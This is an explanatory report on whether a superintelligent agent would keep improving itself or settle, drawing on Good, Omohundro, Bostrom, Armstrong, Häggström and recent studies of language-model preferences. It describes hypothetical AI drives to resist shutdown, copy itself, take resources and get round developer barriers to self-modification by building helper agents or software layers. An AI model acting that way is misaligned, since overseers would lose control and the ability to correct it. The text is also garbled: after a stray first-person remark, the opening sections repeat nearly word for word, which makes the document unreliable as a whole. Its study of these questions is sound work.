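# Would a superintelligent agent keep improving itself, or settle into contemplation or preoccupation?

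## The question and the terms needed to judge it

A superintelligence is an agent far better than any human at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Since the 1960s, theorists have argued about whether such an agent would use its abilities to become still more capable. In this debate, self-improvement means any change an agent makes to itself, or to a successor it brings about, that raises capability. Some theorists expect that the agent would never choose to stop, because capability helps with nearly every goal. Others think it might stop because it has all it wants, turns to thought for its own sake, or becomes absorbed in one narrow pursuit or in its own reward signal.

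People on both sides tend to confuse three claims that differ greatly in strength. The strongest is that every superintelligent agent would improve itself without end. The legal scholar Salib (2024) disputes this claim in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, but reports that most forecasts of AI risk assume an AI would improve itself "to the maximum extent possible" once it could.

A weaker claim is that most such agents would keep improving. The philosopher Bostrom (2012) defends something close to this in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that certain intermediate goals, including cognitive enhancement, help with "a wide range of final goals", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) states his version more strongly in *The basic AI drives*. He expects sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" to have a drive to self-improvement,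 but he allows exceptions, since he says a drive is a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

The weakest claim is that some superintelligent agents could settle, meaning that they would stop seeking more capability, for whatever reason. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives two candidates, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible and one whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible.

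One coherent example of an agent that settles is enough to refute the strongest claim, that every superintelligent agent would keep improving itself. It doesn't refute the claim that most would. Assessing that claim requires specifying which population "most" refers to, because most of the goals one could write down may be very different from the goals of most agents that developers will build.

### Where the question came from

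The question begins with the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine". He gave the idea its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he considered a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. It would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that writers who quote the passage often drop that proviso. Good had opened the 1965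 paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but Barrat found that by 1998 he suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

Good's argument is about what a machine could do and includes no reason why the machine would want to do it. In the 1959 version, the motive clearly belongs to the people who put the machine to work. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher Chalmers stated the missing premise: a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of". He called anything that stops a system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems a "defeater", and he thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. An AI might be disinclined to create a successor because its designers made it that way, or because it was intelligent enough to see that a successor was against its interests. Omohundro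 had already proposed a motive for self-improvement, which is that a better system is better at reaching whatever goal it has. In 2012, Bostrom developed this idea into what he called the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" now often refers to AI systems replacing human researchers and developing other, better AI. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls this the easy version. In the hard version, an AI rebuilds itself in a more efficient design, keeping its memories and goals. Companies have made some progress on the easy version. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. It also cites an estimate by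 the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, mostly because AI helped write code. METR attached substantial uncertainty to that estimate.

In all of this, people decide that the improvement should happen. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, examined existing self-improving agents and found that they rely mostly on fixed loops designed by humans. This is evidence about the agents' capabilities, but little evidence of what an agent would choose if it could decide for itself.

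### Agents, intelligence and goals

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an agent roughly as something that has goals in the world and beliefs about the world, and behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. An agent in this sense need not be conscious. Salib allows that talk of an AI's goals, fears and reasons may be metaphorical, but his argument requires only that the system act as if it had them. The word "wants" can be read the same way throughout.

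Intelligence also has a narrow meaning here. Bostrom uses the word for skill at predicting what will happen and working out how to get things done, without implying wisdom or good taste. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) similarly defines it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Chalmers counts a system as superintelligent if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

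A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. An agent that wants paperclips will also want steel to make them, but it would lose interest in steel if it could get paperclips without it. An agent could also have more capability as a final goal. Chalmers remarks that if the first AI above human level greatly valued creating still greater ones, an intelligence explosion might well be inevitable. Such an AI would have an obvious reason to pursue more capability. The contested claim is that agents that don't value capability for its own sake would still pursue it as a means to their final goals.

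Self-improvement also takes several forms. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) lists what an agent might change: what it can represent, how it searches, how information flows inside it, how much computing power it has, and how it chooses among further changes. An agent could stop improving one of these and still want to improve another.

### Utility, expected utility and discounting

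A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The Alignment Forum's *Utility function* explains that an agent pursuing chocolate ice cream wants the ice cream, not something separate called utility. The number represents how strongly the agent pursues ice cream relative to other things, and doubling every number would leave its behaviour unchanged. The theory allows any ranking of outcomes, so it does not specify what the agent wants.

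Agents rarely know which outcome an act will bring. The expected utility of an act, in the definition of Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Take an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes, with two options:

- Start work now, and make 100 clips for certain: 1 × 100 = 100.
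- Upgrade itself first, with a 60% chance of 200 clips and a 40% chance of only 20: 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 20 = 128.

An agent that maximises expected utility upgrades.

Discounting, or giving less weight to results the later they come, can reverse that choice. Suppose the upgrade delays the paperclips by three years, and the agent multiplies the value of a paperclip by 0.9 for each year it has to wait. The second option is now worth 128 × 0.9³, or about 93, so the agent starts work at once. It chooses differently because it is less patient, not because it is less intelligent or likes paperclips less.

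In a 2008 talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argues that a superintelligence would maximise expected utility because any other agent can lose resources and get nothing for them. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever ending up better off by their own standards. A self-improving system would notice such flaws and remove them if the repair took few enough resources.

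I find no reason to treat this as settled, and neither do the philosophers who have looked at it.

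## The question and the terms needed to judge it

A superintelligence is an agent far better than any human at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Since the 1960s theorists have argued about whether such an agent would use its abilities to become more capable still. In this debate, self-improvement means any change an agent makes to itself, or to a successor it brings about, that makes either one more capable. Some theorists expect that the agent would never choose to stop, because capability helps with nearly every goal. Others think it might stop because it has all it wants, turns to thought for its own sake, or becomes absorbed in one narrow pursuit or in its own reward signal.

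People on both sides tend to confuse three claims of very different strength. The strongest is that every superintelligent agent would improve itself without end. The legal scholar Salib (2024) disputes this claim in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, but reports that most forecasts of AI risk assume that once an AI could improve itself, it would do so "to the maximum extent possible".

A weaker claim is that most such agents would keep improving. Bostrom (2012) defends something close to this in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that certain intermediate goals, including cognitive enhancement, help with "a wide range of final goals", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, uses stronger wording and expects a drive to self-improvement in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design". But he describes a drive as a tendency that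 will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he allows for exceptions.

The weakest claim is that some superintelligent agents could settle, meaning they would stop seeking more capability, for whatever reason. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives as possible examples an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible and one that aims to be as unintelligent as possible.

One coherent example of an agent that settles is enough to refute the claim that every superintelligent agent would keep improving itself, but not the claim that most would. To assess the second claim, we have to specify the population of agents, since most of the goals one could write down may be very different from the goals of most agents that developers will build.

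### Where the question came from

In a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the statistician I. J. Good observed that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine". He developed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which imagines a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that writers who quote the passage usually leave out that condition. Good had opened the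 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but Barrat found that by 1998 he suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

Good's argument concerns what a machine could do and includes no reason why the machine would want to do it. In the 1959 version, the motive clearly belongs to the people who put the machine to work. The philosopher Chalmers stated the missing premise in *The Singularity* (2010), where he wrote that a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of". He used "defeater" for anything that stops a system from exercising its capacity to create intelligent systems, and he thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. An AI might not want to create a successor because its designers made it that way, or because it was intelligent enough to see that a successor was against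 its interests. Omohundro had already proposed a motive for improvement, which is that a better system is better at reaching whatever goal it has. In 2012, Bostrom worked this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" now often refers to something closer to current AI development. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, distinguishes two uses. In the easy version, AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. In the hard version, an AI rebuilds itself with a more efficient design but keeps its memories and goals. Companies have already made some progress toward the easy version. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its model Claude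 had written 80% of the company's merged code. He also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that a year's progress on Anthropic's benchmark scores would previously have taken two years, and that most of the speed-up came from AI help with writing code. METR said the estimate was substantially uncertain.

In all of this, people decide that the agent should improve. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) examined existing self-improving agents in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* and found that they rely mostly on fixed loops designed by humans. That is evidence about capability, and it doesn't show what an agent would do if it could choose for itself.

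### Agents, intelligence and goals

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes an agent, roughly, as something that has goals in the world and beliefs about the world, and behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. An agent in this sense need not be conscious. Salib allows that talk of an AI's goals, fears and reasons may be metaphorical, but his argument depends only on the system acting as if it had them. In this report, saying that an AI "wants" something likewise means only that it acts as if it does.

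Intelligence is defined just as narrowly. Bostrom uses the word to mean skill at prediction and planning, without implying wisdom or good taste. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) similarly defines it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Chalmers calls a system superintelligent if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

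A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. An agent that wants paperclips will also want steel to make them, but it would lose interest in steel if it could get paperclips without it. Greater capability could be either kind of goal. Chalmers grants that if the first AI above human level greatly valued creating still greater ones, an intelligence explosion might well be inevitable. The contested claim is that agents that don't value capability for its own sake would still pursue it as a means to their final goals.

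Self-improvement also covers several kinds of change. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) lists five things an agent might change: what it can represent, how it searches, how information flows inside it, how much computing power it has, and how it chooses among further changes. An agent could have no further use for one kind of change and still benefit from another.

### Utility, expected utility and discounting

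A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The Alignment Forum's *Utility function* uses the example of an agent that pursues chocolate ice cream. The agent wants the ice cream, not some further thing called utility. The number records how strongly it pursues the ice cream relative to other things, so doubling every number changes nothing. The theory also allows any ranking of outcomes and doesn't specify what the agent should want.

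Agents rarely know which outcome an act will bring. The expected utility of an act, in the definition of Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Take an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes, with two options:

- Start work now, and make 100 clips for certain: 1 × 100 = 100.
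- Upgrade itself first, with a 60% chance of 200 clips and a 40% chance of only 20: 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 20 = 128.

An agent that maximises expected utility upgrades.

Discounting, or giving less weight to results the later they come, can reverse that choice. Suppose the upgrade delays the clips by three years, and the agent multiplies a clip's value by 0.9 for each year of waiting. The second option is now worth 128 × 0.9³, or about 93, so the agent starts work at once. It is as intelligent as before and likes paperclips just as much, but it is less patient.

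In a 2008 talk that he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argued that a superintelligence would maximise expected utility because any other agent can lose resources and get nothing for them. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off by their own preferences. A self-improving system would look for such flaws in itself and remove them if the repair took few enough resources.

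Bostrom points out that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or never bets, loses little by keeping some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them. Tarsney bases his proofs on expected utility but calls it a substantive assumption, and he doubts the argument that optimisation must produce agents that maximise it. Expected utility maximisation seems a fair working model for an agent defined by its skill at choosing means, though a real system might fit it badly.

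### Three outcomes, and what absorbs an agent

Endless improvement means that the agent keeps looking for the next gain, however small, and never reaches a point where it would choose to stop. It cannot mean that capability rises forever, because the laws of physics probably limit how capable anything can become, as Chalmers acknowledges.

In a different outcome, the agent upgrades itself until the next upgrade would take more resources than its benefits justify, then puts its effort into its goal. It would upgrade again if it found an improvement worth the resources. The agent could still harm others after it stops upgrading, since it may have much left to do towards its goal, such as making more paperclips.

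The remaining outcome is settling, where the agent stops seeking capability altogether. People often picture this as contemplation or preoccupation, which an outside observer could easily confuse. Contemplation is thinking pursued for its own sake. Bostrom lists it among the values people associate with wisdom, and warns against assuming that a superintelligence would share them. An agent is preoccupied when one narrow pursuit or internal signal captures its attention. Omohundro illustrates this with laboratory rats that had wires in their pleasure centres and kept pressing a button, refusing food and sex.

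An agent absorbed in contemplation or a preoccupation could still keep improving itself. A contemplative agent might want a larger mind to think with, and a preoccupied one might want better means of pursuing its preoccupation.

An agent's activity can also mislead observers about its goals. Bostrom remarks that nobody would say a typical person has a "drive" to fill out a tax return, though most people have good reason to file one. Omohundro's main example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess, yet he expects it to resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, none of which is playing chess. A paperclip maximiser might likewise spend its first century studying physics and making no paperclips, and an observer could easily mistake it for an agent devoted to contemplation.

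### Five example agents

Five imaginary agents, most of them already familiar in the literature, differ in ways that matter to the question.

- The paperclip maximiser wants as many paperclips as possible. Tarsney traces this stock example to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. Every extra clip adds utility, so the goal has no ceiling.
- The 32-paperclip agent wants exactly 32 paperclips. Its utility is 1 if there are 32 and 0 otherwise. This looks like a bounded goal, one that an agent can fully achieve and after which more resources add little or nothing, though Bostrom, who devised the example, doubts that the agent would stop at 32.
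- The reward maximiser wants the highest possible reading on an internal signal. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is a large number in the register, it can skip the chess and raise the number directly. Wireheading is the usual name for this: obtaining reward by altering the signal that measures success instead of succeeding.
- The pi calculator, also from Bostrom, wants to calculate the digits of pi for ever. It does nothing but compute and could pass for a thinker, but what it values is digits, and more hardware would give it more of them.
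- The content thinker wants only to think with the means it has. Thoughts on any added hardware count for nothing in its utility function, so a bigger mind has no appeal.

The content thinker settles because its designer wrote that outcome into its goal. It can still support the claim that some agents could settle, which requires only a coherent goal. The built-in outcome is a problem if the content thinker is used as a forecast, because nothing said so far gives a reason to expect developers to build such an agent or training to produce one. Even this agent might want something from the outside world, if only protection for the hardware it already has.

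### The tests

Eight questions bear on what a given agent would do. The early ones concern its goal and what serves that goal, and the last two concern its successor and everyone else.

1. Does intelligence fix what an agent wants, or could a superintelligence have any of these five goals?
2. Is the next improvement worth its cost to this agent?
3. If capability is useful for most goals, does it follow that most agents would seek it?
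4. Does the goal have a point at which it is satisfied?
5. Can the agent satisfy its goal by changing its own signals?
6. Could thinking itself be the goal, and would a thinker want a bigger mind?
7. Would the agent trust the version it would become?
8. Would rivals and developers let it stop?

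## Does intelligence fix what an agent wants?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". The name refers to the perpendicular axes of a graph, with intelligence along one and final goals along the other, where nearly every point stands for an agent that could exist. On this view, a superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If great intelligence instead brought particular goals with it, every superintelligence would want roughly the same things, and the only question would be whether those things included more capability.

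The thesis depends on the narrow definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent can use that skill for any goal, so an odd goal is not a sign of low intelligence. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, he prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning.

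The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal also has to guide an agent's decisions to count as the agent's goal, and that takes processing power. A mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that developers could easily give a superintelligence the goal they intended.

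### Hume, and how the thesis could survive without him

The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every fact without gaining a new final goal. That would answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would arrive at beliefs that changed what it wanted.

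Hume's theory is disputed, and Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could be true without it. First, beliefs might have some power to motivate, but a strong enough standing desire could override them, so a paperclip maximiser might have some motivation to stop and still carry on. Second, an agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that motivate. Third, a system might be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires, yet still reliably steer the world towards a goal.

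Any one of these is enough, because the thesis is only about which agents could exist. This makes it easy to defend, but little help in predicting which agents people will build.

### Armstrong's argument

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis because he considers the thesis false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as being much less efficient, and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that took twenty years to consult. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

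He begins with agents that could exist in theory. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that pursues whatever reward signal its designer gives it, and in theory no other agent does this better. No computer could run AIXI, so he imagines an AIXI-like being with some goal G trying to design a physically possible machine that would pursue G effectively. Anyone who thinks no such machine can exist has to say that this designer would fail despite its unlimited resources, and that a rich and highly motivated human society would fail after a million years of trying.

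Armstrong next considers human-level AIs that people could build. Human goals vary enormously (his examples include religious saints, serial killers and conceptual artists), and developers could probably reproduce most of them in an AI. Humans pursue an even wider range of things as means to an end. For example, a person with a gun to their head will put all their intelligence into filing papers or pushing buttons in some arbitrary order. Armstrong proposes combining the roles of gunman and captive in one program, where a simple part measures progress towards the goal G and threatens to erase the rest if progress stops. The program as a whole would then pursue G competently.

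The last step extends the argument to superintelligence, where Armstrong distinguishes two ways of denying the thesis. "Incompleteness" is the claim that no superintelligence designed by humans could have certain large categories of goals, and "convergence" is the claim that every such superintelligence would end up with one of a small set of goals. Convergence would have to hold even if the designers knew about it and did everything they could to prevent it. It would also rule out what Armstrong calls an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. This is because a human-level AI with goal G could ask an Oracle which action would best achieve G, and the pair would amount to a superintelligence with that goal.

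A believer in convergence could reply that a superintelligence with the right values would refuse to answer such questions. But they would then have to hold that nobody could ever build a machine that predicts this well and answers regardless of the purpose, which is a strong claim about every possible design. Armstrong admits that his case against incompleteness is weaker, and he doesn't claim to have proved the orthogonality thesis for agents that humans could build.

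### Would understanding morality change an agent's goals?

A superintelligence would presumably understand ethics better than any human, and some philosophers expect this understanding to change what it wants. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, says this would happen only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute all three parts. If any part is false, an agent could recognize that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments without having any reason to care about the violation.

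Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them. An agent might be very good at means-ends reasoning but lack some other faculty that full moral understanding requires.

Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but concedes that his own case against it is partly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not realise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that if it switched, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips. He later acknowledged that he had assumed stable final goals are possible, which is part of what the Tall Order would call into question.

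Even if intelligent agents converged on the same morality, whether a superintelligence would settle would depend on what that morality requires. Häggström cites a case from Bostrom's later work in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence moved by that morality would have strong reasons to convert as much matter as possible into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure, which would require a great deal of technology. A morality that put contemplation or restraint first might lead it to settle instead.

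*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues from biology that the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. In evolved creatures the two are entangled, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reason to doubt that evolution would produce a paperclip maximiser, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that an engineer could build one, and it doesn't show that such an agent is impossible.

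### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. They also accept that AI could improve until it was far beyond human control, a forecast they trace to Good's intelligence explosion. But they think this forecast is about general intelligence, meaning human intelligence and more of it. If so, the two claims together don't imply that an AI with arbitrary goals would escape human control.

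Müller and Cannon's main example is an imaginary Go program with superhuman intelligence. In the usual story, the program realises that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Both thoughts go beyond the board, yet in the same story the program will never come to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, because a system that can look beyond the game to consider its off switch should also be able to consider its goal.

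Häggström replies that the program could consider that thought but would reject it. If "matters more" means more important by the program's own goal, the claim is false for a program that cares only about winning at Go, and intelligence helps an agent avoid false beliefs. The program would also need a standard for comparing its goal with another, and the one it has is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser that considers switching to ecosystem preservation will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, so it will nearly always keep its goal.

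Müller and Cannon can point out that humans reflect on their goals and revise them. But in some of their examples, people change only their means. They describe a general who gives up a battle to win the war, and she wants to win the war throughout. They also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess, and that adult presumably cared about the child's enjoyment before the game began.

Häggström suggests that people try out different life goals partly because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any. An AI that got its goals from training, without anyone writing them down, might be in the same position. The objection therefore gives some reason to doubt that a superintelligence would have one clear and fixed goal, but less reason to doubt that it could have one. It also doesn't show that an agent that can redesign itself must be open to changing its final goal. The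 agent has to examine its own workings to redesign itself, but it can judge each change by the goal it already has.

### When an agent has reason to rewrite its own goals

An agent normally has a reason to keep its final goals, because a future self with different goals would be less likely to achieve the present ones. Bostrom lists four situations that can outweigh this reason:

- Others can see the agent's goals, and it would get better deals if it had goals that they trusted.
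- Others care what its goals are, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
- One of its final goals concerns its own goals, such as a wish to become an agent motivated by compassion.
- Part of its utility function takes up a lot of storage or processing and will almost never affect a decision.

The case about trust has attracted the most attention. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a game in which an AI wants Alice to be nice and promises her a reward for it. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI wants paperclips and will get 100 if Alice is nice and 50 if she is mean, and that giving her the reward uses up 20. Once Alice has been nice, the AI would only lose paperclips by rewarding her. She foresees this, doesn't believe the promise and is mean, so the AI gets 50. If the AI visibly rewrites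 its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as a heavy loss, Alice believes it and is nice. The AI then gets 100 − 20 = 80 paperclips, 30 more than if it had continued to care only about paperclips.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that would usually have to hold before an agent would change its own goals. The agent must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe at least part of its utility function. A more intelligent agent would understand game theory better, so its intelligence would influence which goals it ended up with.

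This counts against a strong form of the thesis, that nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal could last in any environment, but not against the weak form, that nearly every pairing is possible in at least one environment. An agent far more powerful than those around it would have little reason to change its goals to please them. At the other extreme, Miller and colleagues imagine many equally advanced AIs competing for scarce resources, where falling slightly behind means death. Each AI could gain an advantage by giving a little more weight to influencing the others and a little less to what it originally wanted. Unless the AIs agreed to limit this, the survivors would give up nearly all their original goals and might converge on almost the same utility function.

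Even there, the convergence comes from competition, not from the AIs discovering through more thought that one goal is better than the rest. An agent that valued contemplation would face the same pressure as a paperclip maximiser and might have to give up most of its contemplation to survive.

### Do language models want the same things as they grow?

The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises the common inference that hostile AI is likely because it is possible. Armstrong likewise expects real developers to aim for a narrow range of possible goals. What their systems tend to want is an empirical question, which several groups have studied in large language models since 2025.

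Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then tested how well a single utility function could explain each model's choices. With scale, the fit improved and the preferences of different models became more alike. Circular preferences, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models.

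Later work supports some of this and contradicts some of it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models start on the tasks they chose. When the models chose between questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer circular preferences (a correlation of −0.67). When they chose between professional tasks, the trend largely disappeared (−0.25, with 13 models left) once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured options in a particular position. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models, since a preference that depends on position is also incoherent. But a model that loses this bias has not necessarily acquired clearer goals.

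Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most attractive, and had models compare every version with 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a more attractive version at least as often as a less attractive one. The table gives the percentage of seven-version series in which three sizes of GPT-5.4 met this standard.

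| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Time to reason helped at every size, but the largest model was not the most coherent. Yet with reasoning off, that model picked the more attractive of two versions 99% of the time when shown them side by side. Ajayi and colleagues warn that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, so comparing sizes doesn't isolate the effect of scale. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that larger models are more coherent. It separates consistent errors from inconsistent ones, and in an artificial test environment, inconsistent errors came to dominate as models grew.

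A coherent ranking of preferences may also have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that, across seven models, a single ranking predicted an average of 94% of the choices not used to build it. But attempts to use those preferences to get better work out of the models had no reliable effect.

The evidence that models resemble one another is stronger, at least for everyday dilemmas. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin et al., 2026) gave ten American and Chinese models 3,000 situations based on Reddit posts, with possible actions that each expressed a different value. The value profiles of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher, while correlations between individual humans ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of the human spread is probably noise, because each person answered only about a hundred questions. The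 models' profiles also correlated at 0.99 with the human average. The models seem to have converged on the values of the average person in their training data, which one would not expect if intelligence by itself led to a particular goal.

Other results also point to training as the cause. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models become alike because developers train them on overlapping data. Christian (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Those built on Llama favoured words about agency and those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, even when the later training was identical. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company tended to prioritise similar values in difficult trade-offs. *Do LLMs Have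 Values?* (2026) reports that values became more tightly clustered over successive generations of GPT, Qwen and Llama, but that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant moved different models' values in different directions.

None of this could refute a thesis about possibility, because the models are a small sample of possible agents and their developers used similar data and methods. It would count against the thesis if developers tried to give a highly capable system an unusual goal and kept failing because of its capability. The evidence so far slightly favors the thesis. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the new preferences carried over to situations outside the training data.

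The measurements are more useful for forecasting. If developers keep training on human text, the first superintelligences may have values much more like ours than goals drawn at random from all possible ones would be. In the same study, models moderately preferred outcomes that gave AIs more power without coercion, and the strength of this preference did not change with model size. These were answers to hypothetical questions, but they give no sign that a desire for power comes with capability.

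### Contemplation and the drive to improve

Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence would have particular values, including contemplation. Developers might be able to build one that valued contemplation, though he thinks it would probably be easier to build one that valued only calculating the digits of pi. So a contemplative superintelligence is possible, but expecting one requires a reason other than its intelligence, such as how its developers trained it.

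People who expect a superintelligent agent to improve itself endlessly also need a reason beyond its intelligence. Intelligence helps the agent see whether an upgrade would serve its goals, but doesn't make the agent want the upgrade, either as a means or for its own sake.

The content thinker, which wants only to think with the means it has, is a harder case than the other example agents. Its goal refers to its own capability, so it resembles the goals that Armstrong excluded. He excluded an agent that wants to be less efficient because it would not stay intelligent, and because it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. The first reason doesn't apply to the content thinker, which has no wish to become less capable, but the second might. If agents become superintelligent only by improving themselves, an agent that was content with a modest mind would never become superintelligent.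 Developers could still build a content thinker that was superintelligent from the start, or an agent could improve itself up to a level it wanted and then stop. But where agents have to improve themselves to become superintelligent, most of those that succeed will have had some reason to improve.

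## When is self-improvement worth its cost?

Greater capability helps with nearly every goal, but an upgrade takes time and other resources that an agent could have used to pursue its goal directly. Whether a superintelligence would keep improving itself therefore depends partly on how much capability each upgrade adds, how many resources it uses, and how long the agent has to benefit from it.

### Omohundro's argument

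Omohundro argues in four steps that a system with almost any goal will want to improve itself:

1. Once a system is powerful enough, it can change its own software or hardware.
2. A change that makes its algorithms more efficient, or helps it learn faster, improves its performance from then on.
3. The system therefore expects to achieve more of its goal if it makes the change.
4. Since it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, it makes the change. Later versions will want to change themselves for the same reason.

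The system would be careful, because a mistake that altered its goal could do harm for as long as an improvement would do good. Omohundro expects it to study itself in detail before it changes anything.

He also thinks developers could not stop a system from improving itself. If they kept it away from its own code, it would treat the barrier as one more problem to solve. If they made it feel something like nausea whenever it thought about editing its code, it could build another agent to do the editing, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and edit that. Both workarounds depend on the system still wanting the improvement. If creating a more capable successor by any means would violate its final goal, and so would letting one arise in any other way, the system would have no reason to look for a workaround. Such a goal is possible but hard to write without loopholes.

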